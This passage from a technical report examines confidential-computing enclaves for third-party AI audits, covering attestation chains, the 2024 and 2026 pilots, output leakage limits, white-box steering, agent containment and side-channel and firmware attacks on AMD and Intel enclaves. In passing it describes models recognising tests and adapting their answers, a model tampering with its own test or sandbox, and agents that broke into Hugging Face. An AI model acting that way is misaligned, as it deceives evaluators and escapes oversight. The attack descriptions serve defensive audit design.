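Very little of the delay comes from the enclave. With four cores, protection reduced the speed from 2.04 tokens per second to 1.84, or by about 10%. The price roughly doubled because Nitro splits the enclave off from a larger machine, so D and A would have to rent eight cores to use four. Nearly all the remaining difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version for confidential GPUs might cost as little as five times the price of ordinary GPU inference. That estimate now looks pessimistic, given the small losses of speed that Asad and Grunseid measured on protected GPUs. At the L40S's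 speed, a 3% loss would add about 13 minutes to the seven-hour audit, and a 14.4% loss would add a little over an hour.

The effect of quantisation on the score is harder to dismiss. The 4-bit model in the enclave scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit model on the GPU. Much of the gap came from answers the grading program couldn't parse. Excluding those answers, the enclave model's accuracy was 57.4%. An audit of the 4-bit model could therefore underestimate the 16-bit model's dangerous knowledge, partly because the 4-bit model is worse at following formatting instructions.

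Schnabl and colleagues also compared 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions outside the enclave. They counted 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500, and suggest that quantisation may have little effect on toxicity, but these counts are too small to settle the question. With 12 toxic replies in 500, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 4.2%, so a safety-relevant change could easily go unnoticed. The preparation enclave shows where $M_q$ came from, but not whether it behaves like $M$. A should therefore test the version D sells, which is much easier now that a single protected GPU can hold the 16-bit version of a model this size.

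### Attesting how a model was made

The statement $A_{M \to M_q}$ records one step in a model's history. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the other steps. The system runs an operation in an enclave, hashes the inputs and outputs, and has the hardware sign the hashes together with the operation's name and a challenge. The operations include preparing a dataset, training, fine-tuning, quantising and evaluating a model, and producing a single reply.

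For an evaluation, the signed evidence contains

$$h(M),\quad h(M_{tok}),\quad h(D_{te}),\quad h(\text{metric}),\quad GPU_{att},$$

where $M_{tok}$ is the tokeniser, $D_{te}$ is the test data, the metric is the score and $GPU_{att}$ is the GPU's own attestation. The Attestable Audits protocol doesn't list the tokeniser separately. It is the software that cuts text into tokens, and D could change what the model reads by altering it, without touching the weights.

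The statements can form a chain. Suppose D fine-tunes a model $M_0$ on examples of good refusals to get $M_1$, quantises $M_1$ to get $M_2$, and submits $M_2$ to A's audit. These three steps each produce a statement, and the output hash in one statement is an input hash in the next. A regulator can follow the chain from $M_0$ to the score without seeing any of the models. The chain would also help with a dispute about what D trained on, because the first statement includes a hash of the refusal examples. A can't tell from the hash whether its questions were among them, but D and A could in principle agree on another attested program that searches the dataset for them.

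Training data creates a problem that test questions usually don't. A large dataset may not fit in the enclave's memory, so the program has to fetch records from an ordinary disk, usually in random order. C could replace a record after the program hashes the dataset and before it uses that record. The program therefore has to hash each record as it reads it. A normal running hash would give a different value for each random order, so Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the records' hashes together instead. If the program reads each record once, the dataset's hash is

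$$\mathrm{MSH} = \prod_i h(d_i \parallel i),$$

where $d_i$ is record number $i$ and the multiplication takes place in a large finite field. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so reading records 2, 3 and 1 produces the same value as reading 1, 2 and 3. Each hash includes the record's number, because otherwise C could hand over record 3 when the program asks for record 1, and record 1 when it asks for record 3, without changing the product.

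The PAL\*M prototype ran on an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100 and was tested with three language models of roughly four to eight billion weights. PAL\*M reports an overhead below 11% for common operations, compared with the same TDX machine without its measurements. This figure therefore excludes the overhead of running in an enclave.

The product hash is slow. In one experiment, which computed statistics on a large collection of books, the job took 577 minutes with the dataset on disk, about 74% longer than the 332 minutes it took without the measurements. With the dataset in protected memory, an ordinary hash took three seconds of a job that lasted more than five and a half hours. A few thousand test questions easily fit in memory, so A can use the ordinary hash.

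Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, and confirmed their security claims. The model assumes that the hardware works, so it does not cover side channels, devices on the memory bus or physically swapped GPUs.

PAL\*M is better suited to convincing a regulator than to hiding A's questions from D. The party that runs the machine receives the request, and its ordinary software saves the inputs to disk before the enclave reads them. For a double-blind audit, A would first have to encrypt its questions for the enclave, as in the Attestable Audits protocol.

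### Separating two parties inside one enclave

A confidential virtual machine protects everything inside it from C, but it doesn't protect the programs inside from each other. This is a problem in an audit, where D's inference code and A's grading code share the machine. The 2cVM design by Thijsman and colleagues adds a second barrier between them and a Commitment Manifest. The manifest lists the participants, the code and data each one contributes, which pieces of code may communicate, and who receives each output.

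For D and A, the manifest might contain these rules:

- D contributes the weights and a model component, which may read the weights, accept questions and return replies.
- A contributes the question file and a grading component, which may read the questions, send them to the model and receive its replies.
- The grading component may output one score, which goes to both D and A.
- Neither component may use the network.

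D or A sends the manifest to an agent, a small control program in the virtual machine's measured image. The agent locks the manifest and refuses any other until someone resets the machine. D and A then each check the machine's attestation. The agent signs the manifest with the private key matching the public key in that attestation, so both parties can confirm that they see the same rules on the same genuine machine. If a stranger has locked a different manifest first, D and A will notice and upload nothing.

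Next, they upload their components and data. The agent checks which system functions each component requires and rejects any component that requires more than the manifest allows, such as access to files. When everything has arrived, the agent joins the components, runs them and gives each output only to the recipient named in the manifest.

The prototype uses WebAssembly, a code format that web browsers introduced to run downloaded programs safely. A WebAssembly component can't open a file, use the network or read another component's memory unless the surrounding software gives it that ability. This eases the conflict in which D and A each want to hide their own code and inspect the other's. A can know that D's inference code has no declared route out of the machine without reading the code. A still has to trust the agent and the sandbox, which both parties can inspect.

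The sandbox, like a container, can prevent leaks but can't show that D's code runs the model faithfully. A would still need a reviewer to establish that, or D would have to use public inference software.

Thijsman and colleagues measured slowdowns ranging from negligible, for programs that read memory in sequence, to about twofold, for programs that jump around in it. Once a program was running in WebAssembly, switching on AMD's memory encryption caused little further slowdown. Their tests used virtual machines with one or two processor cores and no GPU, so they don't show how a large language model would perform. The prototype also sends its messages unencrypted and doesn't verify who is uploading what. The manifest is probably the more useful part for now. The architecture allows other kinds of sandbox, and Thijsman and colleagues recommend considering hardware-based virtualisation where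 security requirements are higher.

### The 2024 trial

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first test of such an arrangement between a leading AI developer and a government institute. The non-profit OpenMined ran the trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to see whether two organisations could agree on a computation at all. GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio, both public, stood in for the two sides' secrets.

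Each organisation ran a server with OpenMined's PySyft, software that lets outsiders propose computations on data they can't see. A third copy ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, in a virtual machine protected by AMD SEV-SNP with an H100 attached. The trial followed four steps:

1. Each side published a mock version of its asset, with the same format as the real one but invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mocks and submitted it, along with rules on which inputs it could use, when it could run and who would receive the output.
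3. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code and could check the enclave's attestation through Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services.
4. The two servers sent the real assets to the enclave over encrypted channels. The enclave ran the code, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

The mocks let A find mistakes in its program before the test. A has to write that program for a model it has never seen, and a small mistake in the format of a question can ruin a test that A can't watch. The protocols above mostly don't address this problem.

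The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the code and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent nearly 27 minutes agreeing on an evaluation with five rows of data. Both the computing and the human work would take longer in a real test, since real secrets require lawyers and security reviews. The timing is therefore a lower limit on the human effort and is almost no guide to computing speed.

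Participants found that the process showed them too much technical detail. Some wanted a simple sign that everything was in order, like the lock icon that web browsers show for an encrypted connection. The trial also revealed the model's full architecture to the researcher. That did no harm with GPT-2, but a developer would be unlikely to accept it for a commercial model.

### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

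A pilot with real secrets followed two years later. On 27 August 2026, Isaac and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first of two evaluations, using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second, using a private set of prompts designed to elicit content considered harmful in Singapore.

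| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, then Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Test | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased prompts |
| Hardware | AMD SEV-SNP and an H100, on Microsoft's cloud | Intel TDX and an H100, on Google's cloud |
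| Model code | Visible to the evaluator | Partly hidden |
| Attestation services | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google, with NVIDIA's software for the GPU |

The AILuminate prompts covered cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. According to Trask and colleagues, outside suppliers wrote them under strict non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons didn't share them widely even within its own working groups. AVERI encrypted the prompts before they entered the enclave.

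PySyft again managed the exchange, this time in Google's Confidential Space. As in 2024, the enclave runs nothing until both sides have approved the code. Whichever party launches the enclave pays for it and gains no privilege except the power to switch it off. Google's model server received the prompts through a Unix domain socket, which connects two programs on the same machine, so they didn't have to cross a network to reach the model.

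#### Reviewing code that one side wants to hide

Trask and colleagues propose a way for D to hide part of its inference code while A still checks it. A model's code consists of many small operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and most of these come from public libraries such as PyTorch. D's secret is how it combines them. D can therefore black out the secret passages, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that they call only functions on an approved list. If no function on the list can send data out of the enclave or write it somewhere from which it could leave, the hidden code can't either. A can hide its grading method in the same way.

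This addresses the leak problem without a trusted reviewer or a WebAssembly sandbox. It doesn't guarantee a valid test, though, because the hidden arithmetic could include a second, more cautious model to answer prompts that look like test questions.

In the pilot, the method could not cover all the code. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite uses Google's own implementations of some operations, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect or restrict everything that handled its prompts. Google told this to AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.

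#### How much AVERI had to trust Google

Two other shortcuts gave Google more influence over the checks. First, nobody outside Google can rebuild the Confidential Space operating system and get the same bytes, because the build uses private signing keys as inputs. However, the operating system is open source, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. Second, Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust AVERI had to place in Google.

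The arrangement probably protected the evaluators' prompts well against accidents, such as a logging system copying them into a future training set, which are the more likely danger for most evaluators. It protected them much less against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. A company that supplies closed code, runs the machine and approves the attestation could in principle defeat the arrangement without breaking any hardware. Statements in the announcement such as "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" are therefore too strong.

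AVERI could have reduced this dependence by using its own verifier and having someone it trusted review the closed code. Running the audit on another company's cloud would also have helped, although Google might not have wanted to send Gemini's weights there.

#### What came out of the enclave

In the general scheme, the enclave sends the evaluator only aggregate scores, but in the AILuminate test, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its own staff graded them. This was a sensible choice for a safety test, because people can judge a borderline answer about, say, self-harm better than a simple grading program can. However, it gave AVERI the model's full replies, which D may not want to hand over in a larger audit. The grading also took place where the enclave couldn't measure it, so no attestation can link the prompts to a final score, as one does in the Attestable Audits protocol.

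D and A could instead run a second model as the grader inside the enclave and include its hash in the signed statement. They would then have to fit both models into the protected memory, and A would have to check the grader against human judgements beforehand.

The public can't yet learn much about the model from this pilot. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical paper, *Double Blind Evals*, for the findings, but it doesn't give the number of prompts, the model's scores, the running time or the cost. Its figure of less than 5% for computing overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not the pilot. The paper also gives the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. A published hash of the test would have shown which version AVERI used.

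The pilot showed that a company and an outside evaluator were willing to put real secrets into the same enclave. OpenMined regards this as the central milestone that the 2024 trial missed. Using a commercial language model and a closed safety benchmark was new, but MLCommons had already applied the same general technique to encrypted medical-imaging models in Confidential Space.

However, the model Google used in the pilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small and old. The pilot version fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the preview to 17 June 2025, more than 14 months before the announcement. The partners' label, "frontier-class", is therefore generous. Google would have lost far less if somebody had stolen these weights than if they had stolen those of its newest large model, so its participation doesn't show whether it would accept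 the same arrangement before a major release.

#### What would have to change for larger models

Trask and colleagues plan to spread the model across many protected GPUs and hide its architecture from the evaluator. The 2024 team had already warned that the timing of traffic between GPUs in a cluster could leak information, a risk that a single-GPU pilot can't test.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help with models that try to interfere with their own evaluation, because if a model altered its weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But a hash measured at launch doesn't change when the memory changes later. To catch a model tampering with its test, D and A would need a separate monitor that keeps checking while the model runs and that the model can't reach.

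Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck in ordinary audits, as they were in 2024, and that hardware speed no longer is. If D keeps the same inference code and A changes only its questions, they should be able to reuse the contract, the reviewed software and most of the expected measurements. A second audit should then cost much less than the first, as long as D doesn't rewrite its code for every new model.

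## Limiting what leaves the enclave

Even if the hardware works perfectly and C can't read protected memory, secrets can still leave through the outputs, because an audit has to release something computed from both sides' data. A's grading code could write some of D's weights into the results file that A receives. D's inference code could write A's questions into an error log that D collects afterwards. The attestation would be valid in both cases, since the enclave would be running the code that D and A had approved.

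### What a cap on output protects

The simplest defence is to limit how many bytes each party receives. Suppose D's model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 GB, and the enclave releases at most 1 MB to A:

$$\frac{1\ \text{MB}}{70\ \text{GB}} = \frac{10^6}{7 \times 10^{10}} \approx 0.0014\%$$

However cleverly A's code packs the data, A would need about 70,000 audits to copy the whole model.

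Size limits protect weights far better than tests. A thousand questions of 400 characters take up only 0.4 MB, so the same cap would not stop D's code from copying A's entire test into a 1 MB log.

To protect the questions, the parties have to limit what D receives to a few bytes. If D learns only how many of 500 questions the model answered acceptably, there are 501 possible results, which carry at most $\log_2 501 \approx 9$ bits. A 400-character question is 3,200 bits as plain text and perhaps 600 after good compression. D's code would need dozens of runs to leak one question this way, and would have to falsify the score each time.

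Even for D, a 1 MB cap is too high if the secret is small. The key that decrypts the weights is typically 32 bytes. If A's code could read the key, it could copy the key into the results, and anyone who also had the encrypted file from C's disk could then decrypt all 70 GB. The enclave's control program should therefore decrypt the weights and erase the key before A's code starts. D's system prompt and the secret parts of its inference code would also fit under the cap, so A's code shouldn't be able to read those either.

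### Reviewing the code

Mutual code approval, used in both OpenMined pilots, prevents leaks only if the reviewers notice the code that causes them, which may be a single line. For example, the auditor's code could report a score of 95.0273846152 when the true score is 95.0, and use the extra digits to encode pieces of the model's weights.

Redacting parts of the code makes it harder to spot a program that leaks model weights through its results. The tool that Trask and colleagues use blocks hidden code from accessing the network, but that code still has to return a result, and it can use ordinary arithmetic to hide a weight in the decimal places of a score. D should insist on reading the part of A's program that produces the final output, even if the rest of the grading method stays secret.

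A can rehearse on mock assets, as in the 2024 trial. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the same method for a developer's training data. A successful rehearsal doesn't show that the code is harmless, because a program can detect the mock and behave differently on the real asset. A realistic mock of a model may also reveal the real model's architecture. If the model uses a standard interface, D can tell A which one and skip the mock.

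### Confining the code

A sandbox can stop some leaks that reviewers miss. In the 2cVM design, a component can send data only through the channels listed in the manifest. But Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the sandbox doesn't inspect the meaning of the data sent through them. If A's grading component is allowed to output a score, the sandbox will also let through a score with model weights hidden in its decimals.

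Some commercial services confine code less strictly. According to Thijsman and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms restricts outside communication, but the programs inside can apparently see all the data, and participants can later vote to change the rules. They have applied for a patent on their own design, so D and A should check these points with Microsoft before ruling the service out.

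Cutting off the network stops a program from sending questions to an outside server, but the program can still write them to a disk, a crash report or a performance log that somebody reads later. Keeping logs in protected memory and giving D's engineers only an error code from a fixed list is safer, but makes a failed audit much harder to debug. None of these controls prevents a program from signaling through its timing or memory use.

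Schnabl and colleagues start a fresh enclave for each session, which leaves nothing behind for D to collect but also has no record of how much earlier sessions released. Unless someone outside the enclave keeps count, A could copy a little more of the model in every session. D's key broker is a good place to keep the count, because it has to release a key for every launch and can withhold the key once A has used up an agreed total.

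### Fixed formats and aggregate scores

With a fixed output format, D and A don't have to find every trick in the code. The enclave could accept only a whole number from 0 to 500 from A's grading program and reject anything else. Ten category scores, each covering 50 questions, would still carry only about 57 bits. Free text is much harder to control, because word choice and punctuation can carry hidden data. But a fixed format requires A to decide beforehand what to report, and an unexpected finding may not fit.

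A format that allows only totals is especially limiting for A. If the model refuses 95% of 500 harmful requests, A can't tell whether the 25 failures were serious or whether the grading program misgraded some of the replies. A also can't see cheating, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. A model that finds the answer file and copies it gets the same score as one that solves the problem. NIST encourages evaluators to analyse transcripts for this reason.

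Letting only total scores leave the enclave protects the developer less than it might expect. The auditor already knows the questions, so showing the auditor the replies doesn't reveal the test to the developer. Five hundred replies of 2,000 characters come to 1 MB, which is probably far too little to train a good copy of the model. The auditor can also get around the rule by running all 500 questions, then 499 of them, and subtracting the totals to find the score on the omitted question. It is usually better to release a limited number of replies to the auditor and only a rounded score to the developer.

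The 2026 pilot came close to this, because AVERI could read the replies and, as OpenMined reports, Google DeepMind could not. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative and small-scale quantitative findings. Questions can also reach D through a report like this, so A's staff have to be careful about which examples they quote.

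If D refuses to release any replies, a grading model inside the enclave could also sort the failures by severity and return the number at each level. *Auditor in a box* presents a working tool of this kind, an open-source language model that carries out agreed commands on private data. A would then depend on the grading model's judgement, and D's model might produce text that misleads it.

### Looking inside the model

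Some audits need access to a model's internals as well as its replies. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adapt their answers, which makes deception harder to detect from the outside. Yet *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI's founding paper, reported that outsiders' access to model internals was still "highly limited" in January.

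Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave for such tests. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe the design, which gives A four operations:

- *Activation capture* records the numbers that pass between the model's layers. A could use them to train a probe, a small classifier that estimates, for example, whether the model is treating a question as a test.
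- *Steering* changes those numbers while the model runs.
- *Expert-routing analysis* applies to models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A could check whether questions about weapons go to experts that other questions rarely use.
- *Input gradients* measure how much an output would change if the input changed slightly, which suggests which words a reply depends on.

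Steering is probably the most useful of these against a model that recognises tests. In its simplest form, A adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose A has found a direction that represents "this is a test". A can weaken that representation by making $\alpha$ negative, then ask the same questions again. If the refusal rate falls from 95% to 60%, the model may have been refusing partly because it recognised the test. Steering can also disrupt a model in general, so A should compare the result with steering along random directions at the same strength.

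*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a similar architecture, adds that internal access could reveal suppressed capabilities and hazardous knowledge that the developer failed to remove properly.

#### What the auditor may export

Raw activations are too large to export under a tight cap. If the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers and each passes on 8,192 two-byte numbers, a single token produces

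$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 1.3\ \text{MB}.$$

Activations can also reveal the weights. Many steps in a model multiply an input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get $y = Wx$. If A could export 8,192 independent inputs to such a step along with their outputs, it could solve for $W$. A's program therefore has to analyse the activations inside the enclave and release only a summary. A one-byte estimate from the probe for each of 500 questions would total only 500 bytes.

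Pour Demain's *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface between A's code and the model that lets A request measurements but not raw weights. Results leave through a controlled and monitored export pipeline. According to the paper, the underlying enclaves are ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the same gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists in practice.

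#### What Pour Demain has run

Pour Demain tested its approach on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode. It captured activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, and also demonstrated its controls on access and exports. Protection slowed this white-box run by 33.4%, compared with 6.7% for ordinary inference. More detailed timings, apparently from a different model, show where the loss comes from:

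| Configuration | Unprotected | Protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| The same without CUDA graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Without CUDA graphs, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The tool copies out activations with Python code that runs at each layer. The GPU skips that code when it replays a CUDA graph, so the tool has to turn CUDA graphs off. This brings back the launch bottleneck that Asad and Grunseid measured. Apart from that, the tool adds only a few percentage points of overhead.

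A's full slowdown is larger than these percentages, because turning off CUDA graphs also slows the unprotected run used for comparison. The protected white-box run took 4.9 times as long as ordinary unprotected inference, so a two-hour test would take nearly ten hours, which is still acceptable for an audit. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil sells the enclave service used in the trial, think the software could keep CUDA graphs for layers that A isn't studying.

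The trial is good evidence that white-box tools can run on a very large model inside an enclave, but weaker evidence that a developer would allow them, since anyone can download GLM-5.1. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100, which doesn't encrypt the links between GPUs in confidential mode, so C could in principle intercept activations on those links.

### Why agents are harder to enclose

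An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Suppose A wants to know whether D's model can break into a company's network. D and A can approve the software that runs the model, but during the test the model writes new commands and programs that nobody has reviewed. The sandbox also has to contain a model that may be very good at escaping.

If the agent can use the internet, every request it makes is an output. A web address can hold a 400-character question. If D runs a search engine, as Google does, the agent could send A's questions to D by searching for help. Limiting the agent to approved websites doesn't fully solve this, because those sites can record its requests.

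D and A could instead put a simulated company network and saved copies of useful web pages inside the enclave. They would have to review and measure much more software, and the test might be less realistic. A model that fails because a page is missing will look less capable than it is.

A could also run the tools on its own isolated machines, connected to the enclave through an encrypted channel. D wouldn't see the agent's commands, and A already knows the tasks. But D would have to allow far more output. A hundred tasks of a million tokens each would produce about 400 MB of text, at four characters per token. That is 400 times the earlier cap and about 0.6% of the model's size.

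Limiting the speed of the connection would help D. At 10 kilobytes per second, those 400 MB would take about 11 hours to leave the enclave, while 70 GB would take 81 days. MINT Research describes a similar speed limit that Apollo has suggested for evaluators who need large amounts of a model's raw reasoning. Under that proposal, the evaluation would run on machines that the developer controls, so without an enclave D could read A's tasks.

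Totals are also least informative for agents, because how an agent reached its result often matters as much as the result. After agents running on an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. MINT Research reports that the investigators reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. D and A could hardly have written a program in advance to do this work.

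There is little established practice for auditing agents. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left agents out of its best-practice document for evaluators, and both OpenMined pilots tested models on fixed sets of prompts or data. D and A should probably begin with agent tasks that don't need the internet, such as finding a flaw in source code that A supplies, because the files and tools for such tasks can fit inside the enclave.

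## Side channels and other software attacks by the operator

The operator can learn about an audit even if the enclave never sends it anything. The operator's hypervisor controls when the enclave runs, where its memory is stored and when interrupts arrive, and the enclave shares caches and other parts of the processor with the operator's software. A side channel is any path other than the intended output through which information leaks, such as timing, memory access or power use. The operator can also use its control of the machine to make the enclave malfunction.

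Chip makers leave much of the defence against side channels to their customers. Asad and colleagues list side channels among the attacks that AMD's SEV-SNP isn't designed to stop, and Intel excludes leaks through shared hardware from TDX's guarantees. *SNPeek* (2025), which introduces a toolkit for measuring leaks on AMD's chips, calls the existing defences "either not generic or too slow for practical use".

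### Watching the enclave

C manages memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and can temporarily block a page. When the program in the enclave next needs that page, the processor pauses the program and reports the blocked page to C. C records the page, unblocks it and lets the program continue. This gives C an exact record of which pages the program used and in what order, but does not reveal their contents.

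The cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor, reveals the enclave's memory accesses in finer detail. It holds data in 64-byte lines, and C can tell from the timing of its own memory accesses whether the enclave has just used a particular line. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) combined page blocking with cache tests on Intel TDX. Their attack worked on all three Xeon processors they tried and needed no physical access. Hypervisors use page blocking for ordinary memory management, so Intel can't simply remove it.

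Encrypted memory can leak as well. Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *HyperTheft* (2024), describe how an enclave typically encrypts a value $v$ at address $a$:

$$c = P(v \oplus T(a)) \oplus T(a)$$

$P$ is the encryption function, $T$ turns the address into a mask, and $\oplus$ combines two strings of bits. Nothing in the formula changes from one moment to the next, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose A's grading program writes a 1 to a fixed address after each acceptable reply and a 0 after each unacceptable one:

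| Question | Value written | What C sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9F3A |
| 2 | 1 | 9F3A |
| 3 | 0 | 27C1 |
| 4 | 1 | 9F3A |

C can't decrypt 9F3A, but it can see that question 3 had a different result from the others. If C expects the model to do well, C can guess which code means "acceptable" and work out the result for every question.

CipherLeaks, published in 2021, used such repetitions to recover keys from cryptographic software on AMD's SEV, even though the software was written to run in "constant time", meaning that its timing and memory accesses don't depend on the secret. AMD's newer processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, and TDX returns a fixed pattern when outsiders try to read it. C's software can still use the channel on older AMD chips and wherever C leaves the hiding feature off.

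Processors also count events, such as how often a program branches, to help engineers tune performance. CounterSEVeillance (2025) showed that these counts can reveal a secret on SEV-SNP when a program's operations depend on it. AMD has since added counter virtualisation to its recent processors.

Power readings can also leak secrets. In August, AMD (2026) described PowerHooK, an attack that recovers bytes of an encryption key from the processor's power measurements. The measurements are coarse, so the attack replays the same stretch of code until the signal can be distinguished from noise. AMD says SEV-SNP has an option to cut off the hypervisor's access to the power interface. A should require that this option be enabled.

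### Making the processor misbehave

To save time, a processor starts running instructions before it has determined whether they should run. If they shouldn't have, it discards the results, but traces of the data stay in the cache, where an attacker can detect them. Foreshadow used this behavior, called *speculative execution*, to read the memory of SGX enclaves.

Similar flaws still turn up. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes one in Intel's TDX module that could let a malicious confidential virtual machine leak the module's memory one bit at a time. C can start such a virtual machine itself, so renting a machine with no other customers wouldn't help A.

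Plundervolt used the software control for the processor's voltage, which exists for performance tuning. At the wrong voltage, the processor makes arithmetic errors, and an error during encryption can reveal the key. Gloria Z notes that both Foreshadow and Plundervolt could be patched.

Heckler exploited interrupts, which make an operating system stop what it is doing and run a short routine called a handler. Some handlers change values that the interrupted program is using. By sending an interrupt at the right moment, C can, for example, turn a failed check into a successful one. In an audit, that could be the check on the hash of D's weights.

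CacheWarp exploited the delay between a program changing a value in the cache and the processor writing the change to memory. C could make the processor discard the change, so the program continued with the old value. For example, if A's grading program had just raised the number of failures from 24 to 25, the count would go back to 24.

| Method | Documented case | Published | Platform | Response |
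|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative execution | Foreshadow | 2018 | Intel SGX | Patched |
| Voltage control | Plundervolt | 2020 | Intel SGX | Patched |
| Page and cache observation | TDXRay | 2026 | Intel TDX | Intel refers developers to its coding guidance |
| Ciphertext patterns | CipherLeaks | 2021 | AMD SEV | Ciphertext hiding on newer chips |
| Performance counters | CounterSEVeillance | 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP | Virtualised counters on newer chips |
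| Interrupts | Heckler | 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX | Changes to the guest's operating system |
| Cached writes | CacheWarp | 2024 | AMD SEV, including SEV-SNP | Microcode update for SEV-SNP |

Other attacks disable the isolation during setup. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* describes a flaw from October 2025 that affected three generations of AMD server chips. While the machine was setting up the table SEV-SNP uses to check memory accesses, the flaw let an administrator write to that table.

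In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that misroutes memory traffic inside the processor during start-up. Tom's Hardware reports in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* that the attack gives a malicious host full read and write access to protected memory and can forge attestation reports. Shen and Qin write that AMD has responded to the recent attacks on its firmware and microcode with updates that raise the version number in the attestation. A can therefore reject a machine that lacks these updates.

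### The root seed of AMD's Milan chips

That remedy fails if C can forge the version number. SEV-SNP's versioned signing keys are supposed to prevent this, but they all derive from one root seed in the chip. In an attack made public in May 2026, Shen and Qin recovered the root seed from an EPYC Milan processor, part of the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP, without opening the machine.

The attack has two parts. MilanLaunchy exploits a flaw in how the chip's read-only start-up code decrypts the security processor's firmware. C reinstalls an old, encrypted firmware version and tampers with its decryption key, so the processor runs C's own code. This gives C only the key for the lowest firmware version.

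BadFuse then gets the root seed, which the chip stores in 256 fuses. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back. After start-up the chip prevents software from reading these fuses, but not from writing to them. C can therefore write a 1 to one fuse, restart the machine and see whether the signing key has changed. The key changes if the fuse was a 0 and stays the same if it was already a 1. After repeating this for all 256 fuses, C knows the seed.

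By then every fuse is a 1, so the chip's seed is destroyed, but C no longer needs the chip. AMD's certificates are still valid for the keys derived from the original seed, and C can calculate those keys on any computer. C can then sign a report with any measurement and any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls the first part a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it isn't possible on modern firmware. AMD had told Shen and Qin on 29 April that an internal expert saw no need to act on BadFuse, because it depends on MilanLaunchy.

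This answer doesn't help A, because C chooses the firmware, though it may satisfy a company that runs its own servers and keeps them updated. The chip's start-up code can't be changed, and it doesn't stop C from going back to the old version. Updating the firmware therefore no longer restores trust on Milan, since A could insist on the newest version and receive a valid report of it from C's laptop.

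A should refuse Milan chips. Its verifier can recognise them because the certificate chain includes a key for the processor family. Later AMD chips also check the firmware after decrypting it, which prevents MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan and did not establish whether newer chips block writes to their fuses. If newer chips don't, another flaw that lets C run code on the security processor could expose their seeds too.

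### What leaks from a language model

Most of a language model's arithmetic follows the same steps whatever the input. The tokeniser is an exception because it looks up pieces of text in a table, and the part of the table it reads depends on the text.

In an example from Hornetz and colleagues, the tokeniser searches a short list for "Hello", passes the first entry, "PAINT", and stops at "Hello". For "World", it passes two other entries first. Anyone who knows the table's layout can identify each word from where the search stops.

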